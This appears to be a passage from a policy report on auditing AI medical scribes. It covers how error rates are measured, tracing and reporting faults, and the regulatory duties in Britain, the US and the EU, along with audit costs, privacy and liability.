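In the Fox audit, changing the reviewer's instructions more than tripled the share of notes found to have an error, so a clinic should publish those instructions with its results. It should also state whether it counted sentences or notes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study by Asgari and colleagues in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found fabrications in 1.47% of them. If a note has 30 sentences and the errors fall at random, about 36% of notes would contain at least one, so a vendor and a critic could accurately quote very different figures from the same data.

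Fox and colleagues have published their audit method, including every prompt, the model versions and all 618 findings, so other clinics could reuse it. Clinics could also test their AI reviewers as the team did, by having clinicians judge a mixture of upheld and rejected errors without knowing which were which. Without the rejected errors, the test would not have shown that the panel's standard was stricter than the clinicians'.

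An AI reviewer can also put errors in the wrong category. Fox and colleagues cite a British test on radiology summaries in which an AI model treated omissions as unsupported statements, while radiologists distinguished between them. A clinic that relied on the model's categories might ask its vendor to fix the wrong problem.

### From one error to the product

When a clinic amends an AI-drafted note, staff could record the product, its version, the template and the cause of the error. The cause might be misheard speech, the language model, old information from the chart or the doctor's own edit. Ten amendments that seem like isolated mistakes may all involve the same template, which the vendor could then fix. Recording this for 1,500 corrections a year would take 125 hours, at five minutes each.

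It may be hard to find out which version of a scribe wrote a draft. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version identifier for any of the three scribes they tested, so they could only date the drafts. Most were from August 2026, but 121 came from a pilot in June, and the software may have changed in between. Clinics can ask for a contract term that has vendors put a version number on every draft.

When an error suggests a fault in the AI scribe, the clinic should search its other notes for the same problem. Suppose a patient's amendment reveals that the scribe added normal abdominal findings to the note of a telephone call. The clinic has 100,000 telephone notes from that scribe, and a search finds 10,000 with an examination section. Some of these may be correct, such as those recording a blood pressure that the patient measured at home, so auditors should check a sample.

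Auditors should also check some of the other 90,000 notes, since the scribe may have put invented findings under a different heading. Even if a sample of 300 contains no invented findings, about 900 of the 90,000 notes could still be faulty. Auditors don't need recordings to spot these errors, because a doctor can't examine an abdomen by telephone. At two minutes a note, checking 300 from each group would take 20 hours.

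A search can also find some omissions. For example, searching for notes without a diagnosis might find errors like those in the Fox audit, where the scribe left out diagnoses. But searching the notes can't reveal an allergy that the patient mentioned and the scribe left out. To find that, the clinic would need the transcripts, and it may have deleted most of them.

Other clinics using the same scribe may have the same fault and won't know unless somebody reports it. A report to the vendor and the regulator should describe the error and give the product and date, but it doesn't need the patient's name. It might take half an hour to write. The vendor could then correct the software, and the regulator could warn other customers. In Britain, people can report problems with medical devices through the Yellow Card scheme, but many clinicians don't know that it covers AI devices, according to *AI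 in healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson of evidence given to a national commission.

### What the rules require now

None of these measures is a clear legal duty in all three places. The table covers ordinary scribes, which only write up the consultation.

| Measure | United States | England | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the draft | No federal rule | No specific rule | No specific rule, though French regulators recommended it in a draft guide |
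| Label AI-drafted text | No federal rule | Good practice | The AI Act requires a machine-readable mark, with an exception that vendors may try to use |
| Log edits and review time | Activity in record systems, but not reading time | No specific rule | Author and time of each entry, in stages from 2029 |
| Check a random sample | No federal rule | NHS England advises audits but sets no method | No specific rule |
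| Record the cause and product | No federal rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Search for related errors | No duty under HIPAA's amendment rule | Every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data | Every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data |
| Report serious errors | No general duty | NHS England expects reports through local incident systems | No general duty |

The duties are stronger if the scribe is a medical device. In Britain, for example, a device manufacturer must monitor its product after sale, investigate problems and report serious incidents to the regulator. These include incidents that could have caused death or a serious deterioration in health, even if nobody was harmed.

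### When a scribe is a medical device in Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026), a scribe is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment.

Five of the MHRA's nine examples are not medical devices. They produce transcripts, summaries, structured entries for medication or problem lists, clinical codes for conditions named in the conversation, and letters that draw on the patient's record. A clinician reviews the output in each case.

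The other four are devices. Two suggest diagnoses, and a third saves its own transcripts and orders tests without a clinician's approval. The fourth has the same function as the summarising scribe that isn't a device, but its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that similar products could face different rules because they are marketed differently. The Next Web points out that vendors can avoid regulation by describing their scribes modestly. The MHRA has limited this by refusing to accept a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" when the vendor makes medical claims elsewhere. But inserting a diagnosis by mistake doesn't by itself make a scribe a medical device, so a product can drop negations and invent examinations and still fall outside device law.

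BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. The concern is justified, but classifying every scribe as a medical device might achieve less than they hope. Manufacturers of devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, generally declare their own compliance, and only devices in Class IIa or above need certification from an outside body.

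### Self-certification and the national commission

NHS England's list of scribe suppliers had 30 names in October 2026. Suppliers declare their own compliance and submit evidence, including a document on how they monitor performance. NHS England does only "preliminary completion checks", according to its notice for suppliers, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*. It leaves all assurance to local NHS organisations, as it explains in *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*. A hospital that treats the list as proof of accuracy may therefore be relying on checks that nobody has done.

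The notice requires suppliers to hold Class I device accreditation, but NHS England published the current version on the same day the MHRA confirmed that many scribes aren't devices.

That day, the heads of digital technology at NHS England and of the MHRA also wrote to NHS leaders. In NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), they ask boards to ensure that contracts give them rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the vendor's AI model. Hospitals could use such clauses to get version numbers and help with searches.

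More rules may follow, because on 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September. The commission found that manufacturers themselves classify many AI products as Class I, which leaves the products' risks and benefits poorly understood, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It recommended more regular performance reports, improvements to the Yellow Card scheme and fines for manufacturers that break the law.

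The MHRA plans to consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them. It has promised a timetable for all the AI Commission's recommendations by spring 2027, according to its *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). It is also opening a test programme for monitoring AI after sale, but only for medical devices, so ordinary scribes may not qualify. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, may produce evidence about scribes sooner. In *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*, it announced an investigation into their use in hospitals.

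### The American and European rules

In 2016, the US Congress excluded software for administrative support, and some software for patient records, from the legal definition of a medical device. So the Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't review scribes that only draft notes.

The federal certification programme is moving away from rules on AI. Since January 2025, certified record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including how the developer validated it and how well it performs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the October 2026 final rule drops this requirement. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026.

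The change might make little difference to scribes that only draft notes, which may never have counted as predictive tools. But a hospital buying a scribe that also suggests diagnoses can no longer rely on certification for this information and should ask for it in the contract.

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. A scribe that suggests diagnoses or treatments usually needs one. The vendor of such a scribe will have to build in automatic logging and monitor the product after sale, and hospitals will have to keep the logs for at least six months. As of December 2026, these duties had not yet taken effect for medical devices.

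An ordinary AI scribe probably isn't high-risk, because writing up consultations isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 50 separately requires vendors to mark AI-generated text so that other software can detect it, but exempts systems that don't substantially change the meaning of what the user puts in. A vendor might claim this exemption, but it would be hard to defend if the scribe's note turned "no chest pain" into "chest pain".

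### Cost, surveillance and stored recordings

A large hospital group can probably review 300 notes a month, but a small practice may not be able to. Two doctors write about 8,000 notes a year, or 667 a month, so that sample would be nearly half their notes. Fifty such practices could instead each contribute six notes a month to a shared audit. The combined sample would be large enough to find a common product fault, but six notes a month are too few to tell whether one practice's doctors review their drafts carefully.

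Doctors may object more strongly to the log of review times, because it measures them rather than the software. A manager could use it to rank or discipline doctors, who would then leave drafts open long enough to seem careful. Clinics could limit this by looking at figures for whole teams and opening a doctor's log only after the audit finds a serious error in one of that doctor's notes. The log can also help doctors. If it shows them reviewing 20 drafts at nine in the evening, they have evidence that their employer has left no time for the task.

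Keeping recordings for an audit also puts patients' privacy at risk. Sampling makes the risk much smaller, since the clinic would keep only 300 of its 83,000 recordings each month and could delete each one after review. Patients should know about the audit and be able to refuse. But if many people with sensitive conditions refuse, the sample will no longer represent them.

Clinics also have reason to avoid audits because written evidence of errors could help a patient's lawyer, and because the GDPR requires a clinic that finds a fault to act on it. In the US, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 partly reduces the legal risk by protecting some safety analyses from use in lawsuits if a provider prepares them for a listed patient safety organisation. It doesn't protect the medical record itself.

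### Who should pay and answer

The clinic should pay for the routine sample, because it is responsible for what its doctors sign and needs a result that the vendor can't influence. NHS England advises organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A vendor that paid for the audit and chose the reviewers would benefit from a lenient standard.

When the audit finds a fault in a vendor's product, the vendor should pay the costs, including those of finding other affected notes, making corrections and notifying patients. Vendors would then have more reason to test updates before releasing them. Clinics can already write this into contracts, although a small practice has little bargaining power against a large software company. HTN reports that the national commission wants contracts to divide responsibility for controlling risks, so that frontline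 staff aren't "left carrying the full weight" after a product goes into use.

Regulators should set the minimum sample, the review standard and the groups to examine separately, and publish the results by product and version. Otherwise each clinic will measure something different, and buyers still won't be able to compare scribes. Buyers could also set a minimum accuracy score, which Ontario failed to do.

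An injured patient shouldn't have to work out whether the doctor or the software caused the error. NHS England warns that NHS organisations may be liable for harm from AI products because they can't delegate their duty of care, though they can then take action against the supplier. This makes sense for patients, who can claim from the organisation that treated them. Courts have decided few such cases, so it is less clear how claims will turn out. Browne Jacobson reports that, in the evidence to the commission, between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group said the law on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps.
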